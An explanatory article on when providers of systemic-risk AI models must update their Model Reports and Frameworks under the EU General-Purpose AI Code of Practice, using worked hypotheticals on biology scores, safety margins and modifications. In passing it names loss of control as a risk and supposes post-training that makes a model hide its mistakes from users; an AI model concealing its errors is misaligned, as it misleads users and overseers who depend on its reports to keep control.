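# Updating safety documentation for systemic-risk models under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

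## Systemic-risk models, the Code and its two safety documents

A safety document that accurately describes an AI model at release can be wrong six months later. By then the company may have trained the model further, connected it to new tools or given it more computing power. Customers may have put it to uses that nobody tested, and outside researchers may have found a better way to measure its abilities or a way around its safeguards. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, the makers of the most capable models therefore commit to keeping two documents current: a Safety and Security Framework for the whole company (the Framework) and a Safety and Security Model Report for each model (the Model Report). Both go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models.

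### Which models carry systemic risk

The legal basis is the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into their own products. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties.

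Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* quotes in full, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's maker to the businesses that build on the model and on to their users. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models (Article 3(64)), so the threshold rises as those models improve.

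That kind of definition is hard to apply to a model still in training, and the legislators added a compute threshold. Under Article 51(2), as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). A provider can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent, based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

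Training compute is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Its main advantage is that a company can calculate it before the model is finished. But two models trained with the same number of operations can differ widely in ability, and a model can become more capable after release, for instance through new tools, with little or no additional training compute. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware have made it out of date.

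Article 55(1) sets four duties for providers of models in this class. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, placing on the market (when the provider first makes it available in the EU) or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

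Article 55 mentions neither the Framework nor the Model Report, and it sets no interval for revising anything. The duty to assess risks from a model's *use* must continue after release, since most use comes then. The Code sets out how often a provider must reassess those risks and what it must record when it does, both of which the article leaves open.

### The Code and its legal weight

Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, Safety and Security (from here on "the Code"), is for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald,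 Bengio and colleagues, sets out ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. Companies that accept the commitments by signing are called signatories.

Signing is voluntary, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. Companies benefit from signing because Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a tool to ease compliance while outside bodies develop the technical standards. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

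Providers may rely on the Code, but the chapter states on its second page that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Following every measure gives a signatory good evidence in its favour, but the AI Office may still find that it has broken Article 55.

Some commentary gives the Code more legal weight than Article 55(2) does. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, for example, says regulators "will assume" that a provider following the Code meets the corresponding legal requirements. That would be what EU product law calls a presumption of conformity, which requires an authority to treat a product as lawful until it can show otherwise. Article 55(2) grants this presumption only to providers that comply with harmonised standards, and only as far as those standards cover the duties in question. The passage on codes of practice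 includes no such presumption.

The EU settled any remaining doubt in July 2026, when it amended the Act through the so-called Digital Omnibus on AI. Recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". For that reason, the amendment also removed from Article 56(6) the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision of general effect. The Commission must still assess whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, publish that assessment, and keep monitoring whether the code achieves its objectives. The text contains two drafting slips that do not affect the conclusion. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved code of practice", and the recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, where it seems to mean 55(2).

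For signatories, the AI Office focuses on whether they adhere to the Code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing. Providers that haven't signed have to report the measures they have taken and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. They may also receive more requests for access to their models and for information, including about modifications made over a model's whole life. They therefore still have to account for changes to their models, but not on the Code's timetable.

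The AI Office plans to review the Code itself at least every two years, and signatories would then be invited to sign any new version.

### Signatories and dates of application

In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign and is not on the list, but any Meta model with systemic risk still falls under Article 55.

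The number of companies on the list is a poor guide to how many keep a Framework. The Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, and many of the 21, such as the Italian telecoms operator Fastweb, are on the list for the other two chapters. A company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model may still adopt the safety measures, but the Commission expects it to specify which models it will apply them to. The list also changes over time. The European Commission page of April 2026 included a company called Accexible, which was no longer listed by September.

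The duties took effect in stages. The page *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the relevant articles as they stand after the Omnibus:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties on general-purpose models, Article 55 included, for models placed on the market from that day |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties, with fines among its means |
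| 2 August 2027 | Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 must have brought them into compliance |

A model that a company first offered in the EU in June 2025 has until August 2027 to comply with Article 55, while a successor released in October 2025 had to comply from the day of its release. Companies replace their leading models quickly, so the transitional period probably covers a shrinking share of the models in use.

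The Omnibus changed none of these three dates. It did amend both articles that contain the timetable, and it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems (systems used in sensitive fields or as safety parts of products) to December 2027 and August 2028, which may be why some readers took it for a general delay. The provisions on general-purpose models kept their wording. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, likewise notes that the Omnibus neither suspends nor defers the obligations for these models.

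### The Framework and the Model Report

The Framework sets out a company's rules for handling systemic risk, and the Model Report shows how the company applied them to a particular model. Much of the content in the two documents corresponds.

| | Framework (Measure 1.1) | Model Report (Measures 7.1 to 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | The criteria, and the reasons for choosing them | A detailed argument that this model's risks are acceptable |
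| Testing | The points in a model's life at which the company runs lighter tests | All results that bear on systemic risk, with the methods behind them |
| Safeguards | In outline, those that each level of risk would call for | Those in place for this model, and their limitations |
| Outlook | When the company expects to have a model above the highest risk level it has reached so far | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months |
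| Outside influence | Whether and how governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed | Whether they had one in this case, with any available reports by outside evaluators |

The Framework states when the company will run its lighter tests, which may be automatic. They can be due after a set period, at a given amount of training compute, at a stage of development, or when the company gives more users access to the model or equips it with new tools. The Framework also forecasts when the next risk level will be reached. These forecasts may be date ranges or probability distributions, and the company must state the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. The Framework also records who in the company is responsible for which risks. Lastly, it describes how the company revises the Framework and determines that a new version is "confirmed", which in the Code means that it has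 received the approvals that the company's governance rules require.

A Model Report is longer and far more specific. It opens by describing the model's architecture and training, its capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its tools, computing power and setting allow it to do). The company explains how people have used the model and are likely to use it, including any use in developing or checking other models. The company also lists the versions on offer and how their risks and safeguards differ. Finally, it specifies the model's intended behaviour, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything).

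The central part of the document, under Measure 7.2, is a detailed argument that the model's systemic risks are acceptable (the Justification). The company must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the Justification would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, that is one of the grounds for an update. The company must also describe how it decided to proceed.

Under Measure 7.3, the company reports its estimate of each risk and compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. It supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can form its own view of the scores. It also describes its security measures and the attackers they are meant to stop. Measure 7.4 adds the reports of independent evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification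 if no independent evaluator took part in the testing. Under Measure 7.5, the company should tell the AI Office if the model's development has revealed something that alters the risk landscape, such as a new training technique or reasoning traces that humans find harder to read.

The report is based on what the Code calls a full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process (the Full risk assessment). The company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must do this before release and again for later updates, though it need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate.

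Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their Model Reports, and one report may cover several models if the company's handling of one cannot be understood without the others. The public sees considerably less than the AI Office does, because signatories publish only summaries, with sensitive material removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks (Measure 10.2).

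### Risk tiers, acceptance criteria and safety margins

Both documents depend on a judgement that a risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.1 governs how a company makes it. Four risks need attention whatever the model. Samwald and colleagues call them the specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, where a model makes such attacks or accidents easier or worse;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
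- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems;
- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

For each of these risks, the company defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level, so a company whose model has reached the top tier must define a higher one. For any other systemic risk it identifies, the company may use different acceptance criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It then explains how it uses the tiers or criteria to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

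The comparison must include a safety margin that takes into account three possibilities named in the Code. The source of the risk may grow, for example because the model improves after the assessment. The assessment may have missed something, for example because testers failed to bring out all that the model can do. The safeguards may fail because someone circumvents or disables them. Suppose a company sets a cyber tier at solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks and its model solves 45%. Without a margin, the model is well below the tier. But if the company expects better tools to add 10 percentage points in the coming months, and knows its earlier tests came out about 8 points too low, it should plan for 63% and treat the tier as reached.

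A wider margin can also keep a Model Report valid for longer. A company that allowed 10 points for better tools can add such tools without revising its justification, while one that allowed 2 may have to revise it after a modest upgrade. The Code prescribes no figures. Signatories choose their own tiers, tests and margins but must justify them, so two companies could in principle reach different verdicts on equally capable models. Under Measure 4.2, any company whose model poses unacceptable risks, or foreseeably soon will, must take measures to make the risks acceptable before it proceeds, and where necessary it must restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

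## The test for updating a Model Report

Companies keep changing systemic-risk models after release, mostly in small ways, and the Code doesn't require a new Model Report for each change. Under the first paragraph of Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Justification, its argument that the risks are acceptable, "has been materially undermined". A change to the model matters under this test only if it affects that argument.

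### What the wording requires

The premises of a Justification include the test scores, an allowance for what the tests may have missed, the strength of the safeguards, and assumptions about who will use the model and how. An event that invalidates one premise can undermine the argument even if the conclusion is still true. Suppose a company argued that its model was safe because a filter blocked questions about pathogens, and researchers then published a way around the filter. The risk may still be acceptable, perhaps because the model's answers about biology are too basic to help anyone. But the company gave the AI Office a different argument, so it has to update the report to make the new one, which it can do without admitting that the model is dangerous.

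The phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" sets a standard of evidence lower than proof. The standard also reads as objective, meaning that it depends on what a reasonable person would believe from the evidence the company has, whatever the company's managers concluded.

The word "materially" excludes trivial damage to the argument. The Code's glossary defines some 35 terms, but not this one. On an ordinary reading, the damage is material if the AI Office could no longer rely on the argument as it stands. A half-point change in a score far below any risk tier would not be material.

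A model can therefore change without an update being due under this test. If a company improves its model's French or connects it to a calendar, and neither change affects a premise of the Justification, the report can stay as it is. An update can also be due for a model that has not changed since its release, because testers have learned to elicit more of its capabilities or someone has found a weakness in its safeguards.

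Measure 7.6 gives five examples of grounds for an update:

- a condition that the company itself listed in the Model Report has occurred;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will;
- the model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed materially, or will;
- a serious incident or a near miss (a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not) has involved the model or a similar one;
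- new developments cast doubt on the tests behind the report, materially improve on the available methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

These are examples, so other events can also count. It is less clear how the examples relate to the general test. On a literal reading, each one is itself a ground for an update, so a material gain in capability would call for an update even if it had no bearing on any systemic risk. But if the examples are read with the sentence that introduces them, they are typical ways for a Justification to fail, and a company may show that its own still holds. The second reading fits better with recital (c), which ties the level of detail in documentation to the size of the risk. A company that relies on this reading should still be ready to explain why a listed event did not undermine its Justification.

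The general test concerns a Justification that "has been" undermined, but the second and third examples also include changes that are still to come. A company that plans a major upgrade therefore can't assume its old report remains sound until the launch.

### Conditions stated in advance

The first ground depends on the failure conditions that the company listed at release under Measure 7.2, point 2. The company therefore commits to a view of what counts as failure before it knows the results of later tests.

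In a hypothetical case, a company's Framework contains a risk tier for biological weapons that begins at a score of 50% on a test of practical biology. The company has set a safety margin of 8 points, so it accepts that a model is below the tier only if the model scores 42% or less. Before release, its model scores 38%. In the Model Report, the company argues from this score that the biological risk is acceptable, and it adds that the argument would no longer hold if the model scored above 42%.

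Five months later, the company's testers have found better prompts and have begun to let the model check its own answers. Testers use these methods, called elicitation, to measure the full range of what a model can do. Without further training, the model now scores 44%.

That is still 6 points below the tier, but the Justification relied on a distance of at least 8 points, so the condition in the report has occurred. The company doesn't need to debate whether a rise from 38% to 44% is material, because it settled that question when it wrote down 42%.

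Conditions need not be numerical. A company could state that its Justification would fail if someone published a reliable way around its filters, or if customers connected the model to laboratory equipment. The company only has to list conditions it can reasonably foresee, and the other four grounds cover those it can't. Those grounds also matter when a result stays just inside a stated limit. If the model had scored 41%, the condition would not have been met. But a technique that adds 3 points in biology might add 10 on a hacking test, and the company would then have to consider whether its earlier cyber risk assessment was still accurate.

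### How grounds come to light

The company in the example found the 44% only because someone repeated the test. Measure 1.2 therefore requires signatories to assess risks continuously throughout a model's life, though not always with the same effort.

The least demanding form of assessment is the lighter test, which doesn't have to meet the standards that Appendix 3 of the Code sets for full model evaluations. The company must run these tests at the trigger points laid down in its Framework. Reaching a trigger point is not itself a ground for updating the Model Report, but the test result can be if it undermines the Justification. Other evidence comes from reports of serious incidents and from post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a model from its release until its retirement.

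Depending on what this shows, the company widens or deepens its assessment, or goes straight to a Full risk assessment. Suppose the company runs an automated version of its biology test every month, and in the fifth month, with the new prompts, the score is 43%. Automated scores can be noisy, so the company repeats the test under stricter conditions and gets 44%.

The time for completing an update runs from the moment the company becomes aware of reasonable grounds, so it matters which of these two results provided them. One could argue that the first did, since reasonable grounds require less than proof. But the option of deepening the assessment would have little use if every early signal made a Full risk assessment compulsory. The most workable reading is probably that a company must check a signal but may take the time to do so.

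The choice of trigger points also matters. The 44% arose without new training, so a company that tested its models only after new training would have missed it. A monthly test would have caught it, but the Code lets each company choose its own trigger points.

### From the grounds to a new report

Measure 1.2 requires a Full risk assessment whenever the test in Measure 7.6 is met, and the updated report must reflect its results, so correcting only the affected paragraph isn't enough. This is probably because the Justification has to cover every identified risk and the overall risk, and one piece of evidence can be relevant to several of them. For the company in the example, the assessment would run as follows.

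1. **Identifying the risks.** The company reviews its list of systemic risks and the scenarios in which each could lead to harm. At 44%, the model might be able to guide a beginner through a step that had seemed to need an expert.
2. **Analysing them.** It runs the biology evaluation again to the full standard, revises its account of how harm could come about, and makes a new estimate of the probability and severity. It also tries the new elicitation methods on its other tests.
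3. **Judging whether they are acceptable.** With the margin of 8 points, a score of 44% counts as 52%, so the company must treat the tier as reached. This alone doesn't make the risk unacceptable. If the safeguards that the Framework calls for at this tier are in place and effective, the company may be able to justify the risk with a new argument.
4. **Reducing them where needed.** If the safeguards fall short, the company strengthens them and begins again at the first step, restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary.

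The company could not avoid the update by shrinking the margin to preserve the old Justification, because it would have to set out the new margin in the report and defend it. It could argue that part of the 8 points was there in case the first round of tests had missed something, and that less uncertainty remains now that the new methods have found some of what was missing. But under Measure 4.1 the margin should take into account the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and the company has just learned that its first result was at least 6 points too low, which is a reason for a wider margin.

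Measure 1.2 of the Code requires companies to reduce risk continuously while they assess it, so a company that finds a serious weakness should act on it without waiting to finish the report.

The company may reuse earlier work that is "still appropriate", which under the glossary means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. In the example, it could reuse a recent review of the scientific literature on pathogens. It could also reuse a study of how far the model can sway voters, provided that better prompts would not have changed the result. The earlier hacking tests are more doubtful, because the company ran them with the same prompting methods that turned out to be too weak in biology. The company also needs to review its security, because it has to choose the attackers it defends against in light of what its model can do, and a model that is better at biology is more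 dangerous if stolen.

The updated Model Report must contain up-to-date versions of everything in Measures 7.1 to 7.5, from the description of the model to the plans for the next six months. This includes a new list of conditions under which the new Justification would fail, because the 42% limit no longer serves any purpose. Commitment 7 allows a company to refer to information it has already given the AI Office in other reports instead of repeating it.

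The company must also add a changelog that describes how and why it updated the report, with a version number and the date of the change. In the example, the entry could record that the biology score had risen from 38% to 44% with better elicitation, that a stated condition had occurred, and that the Justification now relied on safeguards instead of the distance from the tier. The AI Office can then see which ground led to the update without comparing two long documents. But the Code does not require the changelog to include the date on which the company learned of the grounds, so the changelog alone will not show whether the company acted within a reasonable time.

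### Companies as judges of their own argument

A company that wrote a Justification is also the first to decide whether the Justification has failed. It has some incentive to decide late, because an update means a Full risk assessment and may end in restrictions on a profitable product. The test also seems to reward companies for being vague. A company that commits itself to 42% has to act if its model scores 44%, whereas a company that claimed only that its model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons could keep its claim at almost any score.

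The Code answers part of this objection. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification that includes the safety margins, and Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for the four specified risks. A vague justification therefore already falls short at release. The company must also report all its relevant test results. If the AI Office has the tier, the margin and the score, it can calculate the 42% figure even if the company left it out of the list of conditions. An empty list would also be hard to defend, because it would imply that the company could foresee no way for its argument to fail.

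The remaining four grounds don't depend on how the company phrased its argument. A serious incident counts as one regardless of what the company wrote about filters in its Justification. Because the wording is objective, the AI Office can cite a result in the company's own test logs to argue that the company had reasonable grounds, even if its managers thought otherwise.

Recital (i) supports this approach. It calls for a purposive interpretation, which means reading a rule in light of its aim where the wording leaves room. The stated aim is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a reading that let the vaguest arguments go longest without an update would defeat it. However, the recital can only guide how duties found elsewhere are interpreted, not create new ones.

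Most of these replies also depend on the AI Office knowing what the company knows, but the company sees the evidence first. Measure 10.1 helps a little because it requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. Outside evaluators also help, because a company normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

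The objection is weakest where good tests exist, as in the biology example, and stronger for harmful manipulation or loss of control, where it is harder to say what a score of 50% would mean. Where the Code lets a company use other criteria instead of measurable tiers, a vague Justification could remain in place for a long time. Guidance from the AI Office could reduce this problem, and under recital (i) signatories must read the Code in accordance with that guidance. The experts who chaired the drafting asked the AI Office to explain, on an ongoing basis, how companies can comply as the technology develops. Their statement is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial web edition by a non-profit organisation.

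### How the drafters arrived at the test

The drafters first proposed a regular schedule. The December 2024 *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies reassess every released systemic-risk model at least every six months, or sooner if they perceived a major change of circumstances, had major reasons to doubt previous results, or learned of a breakthrough in the science of evaluation. It also suggested targets of rerunning all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier, and half of those relevant to lower tiers, every six months.

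The word "perceive" would have let a company avoid updating its report by not looking for reasons to do so. The final wording is stricter because it refers to reasonable grounds. The second draft already required the Model Report to state the conditions under which its conclusions would fail, but it didn't require the company to reassess the model if those conditions occurred. It also had no measure on updating the report. The closest provision required the company to include outside assessors' reports on a released model. The drafters explained that they had tried to avoid unnecessary documents and updates.

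The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which the same thirteen experts presented in March, replaced the six-month cycle with what they called more flexible trigger criteria. They placed these under the commitment on Model Reports and said the aim was to avoid unnecessary work. They also removed the numerical targets, in several cases because they considered them vulnerable to "specification gaming", or meeting the letter of a target while missing its purpose. For instance, a company could rerun all its tests on schedule even though they were out of date. The third draft kept a commitment to assess whether the Framework was adequate and to update it based on the findings.

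The final text of July 2025 combines triggers with a calendar. The differences from the second draft are considerable:

| | Second draft (December 2024) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessing a released model | Every six months for all systemic-risk models, or earlier after major changes or doubts | When the Justification has suffered material damage, and every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
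| Updating the Model Report | No separate measure | Required in both cases, with a changelog |
| Sending the Model Report to the AI Office | By the time of release; no deadline for updates | By the time of release; updates within five business days of confirmation, with a possible delay of up to 15 business days |
| Assessing the Framework | Adequacy every six months, adherence six months after a model's release | Both every 12 months, or earlier if there are grounds |
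| Sending Framework documents to the AI Office | Updates and adequacy assessments within five business days | The Framework and its updates within five business days; no such rule for assessments |

The final text is mostly more lenient about the Framework, since the interval has doubled and companies no longer have to submit their assessments routinely. For the Model Report, fewer models are subject to a fixed interval, but companies now have a duty to update the report itself for every systemic-risk model, which the second draft did not spell out.

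The exceptions to the new six-month rule make the general test more important than it looks in the table. One exception applies when a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed since the last report. In the biology example, the testers discovered an ability the model had always had, so on a literal reading the company wouldn't have to make a six-monthly update. Under the second draft, the compulsory round of tests would have been due a month later and would probably have revealed the 44% anyway. Under the final text, the discovery depends on the company's own trigger points and monitoring, and the duty to report it depends on the first paragraph of Measure 7.6.

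## What counts as a material change to a model

Two of the five grounds for updating a Model Report concern changes in the model or in how people use it, and both apply only if the change is material. The Code doesn't define "material" or set a threshold for it in benchmark points, training compute or users. Companies have to work out the meaning from the rest of the Code and, in part, from guidelines the Commission published in the same month.

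### Changes in the model and in its use

Point 2 of Measure 7.6 covers a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of how these can change: further post-training, access to additional tools, and more inference compute. Post-training is any training after the main run, which gives a model its general abilities. Companies use post-training to improve particular skills and teach the model what to refuse. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to answer a request. With more of it, a model can reason for longer, or try several answers and keep the best.

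None of the three is material in itself, and other changes can also count. For example, a company that lets its model act without first asking the user's permission reduces human oversight, which Appendix 1.3.3 lists among the sources of systemic risk.

A change in a model's propensities is enough to count as material, even if no capability score changes. For example, post-training might make a model more inclined to hide its mistakes from users. That change is material if the company had argued that people could keep control of the model partly because it reports its own errors.

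Point 3 covers the model's use and its integration into AI systems, the products that companies build around a model. The glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory or by anyone else, so customers can cause a material change even if the company does nothing and the model itself stays the same. The baseline is the use and integration that the company described in its Model Report. If the report assumed that customers would use the model for office work, but electricity companies now use it to run parts of their grids, that assumption no longer holds.

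A rise in the number of users may also be material, depending on the risk. A hundredfold increase matters a lot for harmful manipulation, which depends on reaching many people, but less for biological weapons, where a single capable user may be enough.

As a working definition, a change is material if it could alter the company's conclusion about a systemic risk, or the reasons the company gave for that conclusion. Three approaches to interpreting the Code support this definition: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies these approaches to a different part of the Code, but a company can use them here too. In ordinary usage, a material change is one that could affect a decision. In the surrounding text, the word mostly relates to risk: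 Appendix 2 refers to a "material increase in the systemic risk", and Measure 1.3 to safeguards that have become "materially less effective". The purpose, under recital (i), is to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

### One model, many versions

In the Code, "model" usually means more than one set of weights (the numbers learned in training). According to the glossary, one model may have many versions, such as those fine-tuned for different purposes, connected to different tools or protected by different safeguards.

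In risk assessment, the word "model" covers all the versions that together make up the model's systemic risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A company therefore can't base its Justification on the best-protected version alone. If it offers a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to a few laboratories, the Justification has to cover both.

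A new version can be a material change to an existing model even if the older versions stay on the market unchanged. Whether it is depends on how much risk it adds. A tenth version that is weaker than the other nine, has the same safeguards and reaches the same customers adds little risk.

The glossary defines "model" more narrowly, as a single version, where the Code compares models with each other. A company can therefore compare a new version with an earlier version of the same model.

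### Later development by the same company

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how far a model can develop before it becomes a different model, which the glossary doesn't settle. They interpret the AI Act, but under recital (i) they also guide the reading of the Code. They don't bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

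In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the training on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Any later development of the model by or on behalf of its provider, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad reading because some common techniques make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Its examples are distillation (training one model to imitate another), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer computing resources) and merging the weights of several models. Law firms read the passage the same way. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) identifies the pre-training run as the central concept, and Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) concludes that a provider's own adaptations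 never result in a new model.

A company places a model on the market only once, and the duty to complete a full risk assessment before doing so also arises only once. If the company then releases five much stronger versions from the same pre-training run over two years, each of them is still the same model under the guidelines. This makes the rules on updates more important, because the old Model Report may no longer cover the model. Whether the new versions need a new assessment depends on Measure 7.6, and so largely on what counts as a material change. The product name does not affect this, since a company can sell the same model under a new number.

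The broad reading also affects the transitional period. According to the European Commission, the August 2027 deadline for a model released before August 2025 applies throughout its lifecycle. A stronger version released in 2026 therefore seems to have the same deadline if it comes from the same pre-training run, but a successor from a new run doesn't.

### Modifications by other companies

A company that modifies another company's model, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the training compute used for the modification is more than a third of that used to train the original model.

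Modifiers often won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. Suppose a company trained a systemic-risk model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A modifier that knows this becomes a provider if its modification uses more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations, while one that can't find out or estimate the figure becomes a provider above about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a sixth as much.

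A modifier that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the duties in Article 55. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. If thousands of customers each fine-tune a model a little, none of them becomes a provider, but together they may materially change how the model is used.

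It isn't always clear who has modified a model. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. This suggests that the company may be responsible for the fine-tuned model as a version of its own.

The Commission designed the one-third criterion to decide when a modifier becomes a provider, not when a change is material under Measure 7.6. As Orrick notes, the final guidelines explicitly state that the threshold does not apply to the original provider. It would also be a poor measure of risk. For the model in the example, post-training with 6 × 10²³ operations uses only 1% of the original compute, but it could raise the model's cyber scores considerably if the training data consisted of hacking exercises.

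The criterion may change. The Commission expected few modifications to meet it at first and has said it will review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025 and lists no amended version. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports on a later set of questions and answers, in which the Commission explained that obligations may shift with the level of modification and with operational control over the resulting system. A count of training operations doesn't measure operational control.

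"Substantial modification", a term similar to "material change", comes from the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on the term, but these will not determine when a company has to update a Model Report.

### The similarly safe or safer model

The Code comes closest to a measurable test in Appendix 2, which lets a company treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" if a comparison with a "safe reference model" shows no material increase in risk. The company then need not appoint independent external evaluators, give them access after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also notes this last exception. The company must still comply with the first paragraph of Measure 7.6. The conditions for "similarly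 safe or safer" status show in some detail which differences the drafters considered immaterial.

The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model can be similarly safe for harmful manipulation but not for cyber offence. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

1. After identifying the systemic risks, the company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the model could lead to the harm in question.
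2. The model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant light-weight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that cause no material increase in the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances, safeguards or similar characteristics that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

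The second condition is not enough by itself, because two versions could have identical benchmark scores even if one of them has no filter or can control a laboratory robot. The third condition covers such cases.

A model can serve as the reference only if it meets three conditions. First, either the model was on the market before the Code was published, or the company found its risks acceptable in a completed Full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report. Second, the company must know enough about the model's characteristics. The Code assumes this for the company's own models, and for other models if the company has all the information that a Full risk assessment would require, including the weights. A competitor's model that the company can only use online is therefore hard to rely on, and one with published weights may not qualify if too little else is known about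 it. Third, the company must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The company must allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This margin counts against the company, unlike the negligible margin of error allowed in the second condition. Suppose the reference and the new version both score 60 on a benchmark that can be wrong by 4 points either way. The new version's true score might be 64 and the reference's 56. With this test, the company can't dismiss a gain of 4 points as measurement error. It needs a more precise test or other evidence that the risk has not grown.

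A reference model can lose its status, for example because testers discover that it is more dangerous than its assessment suggested. The company then has six months to find a new reference for each model it had compared with that one. If it doesn't, it must treat the compared model as subject to the whole Code and complete every part of the Full risk assessment that it had skipped or shortened. The test in Measure 7.6 still applies during those six months, so if the discovery also undermines the compared model's Justification, the company can't use the six months as a reason to delay the update.

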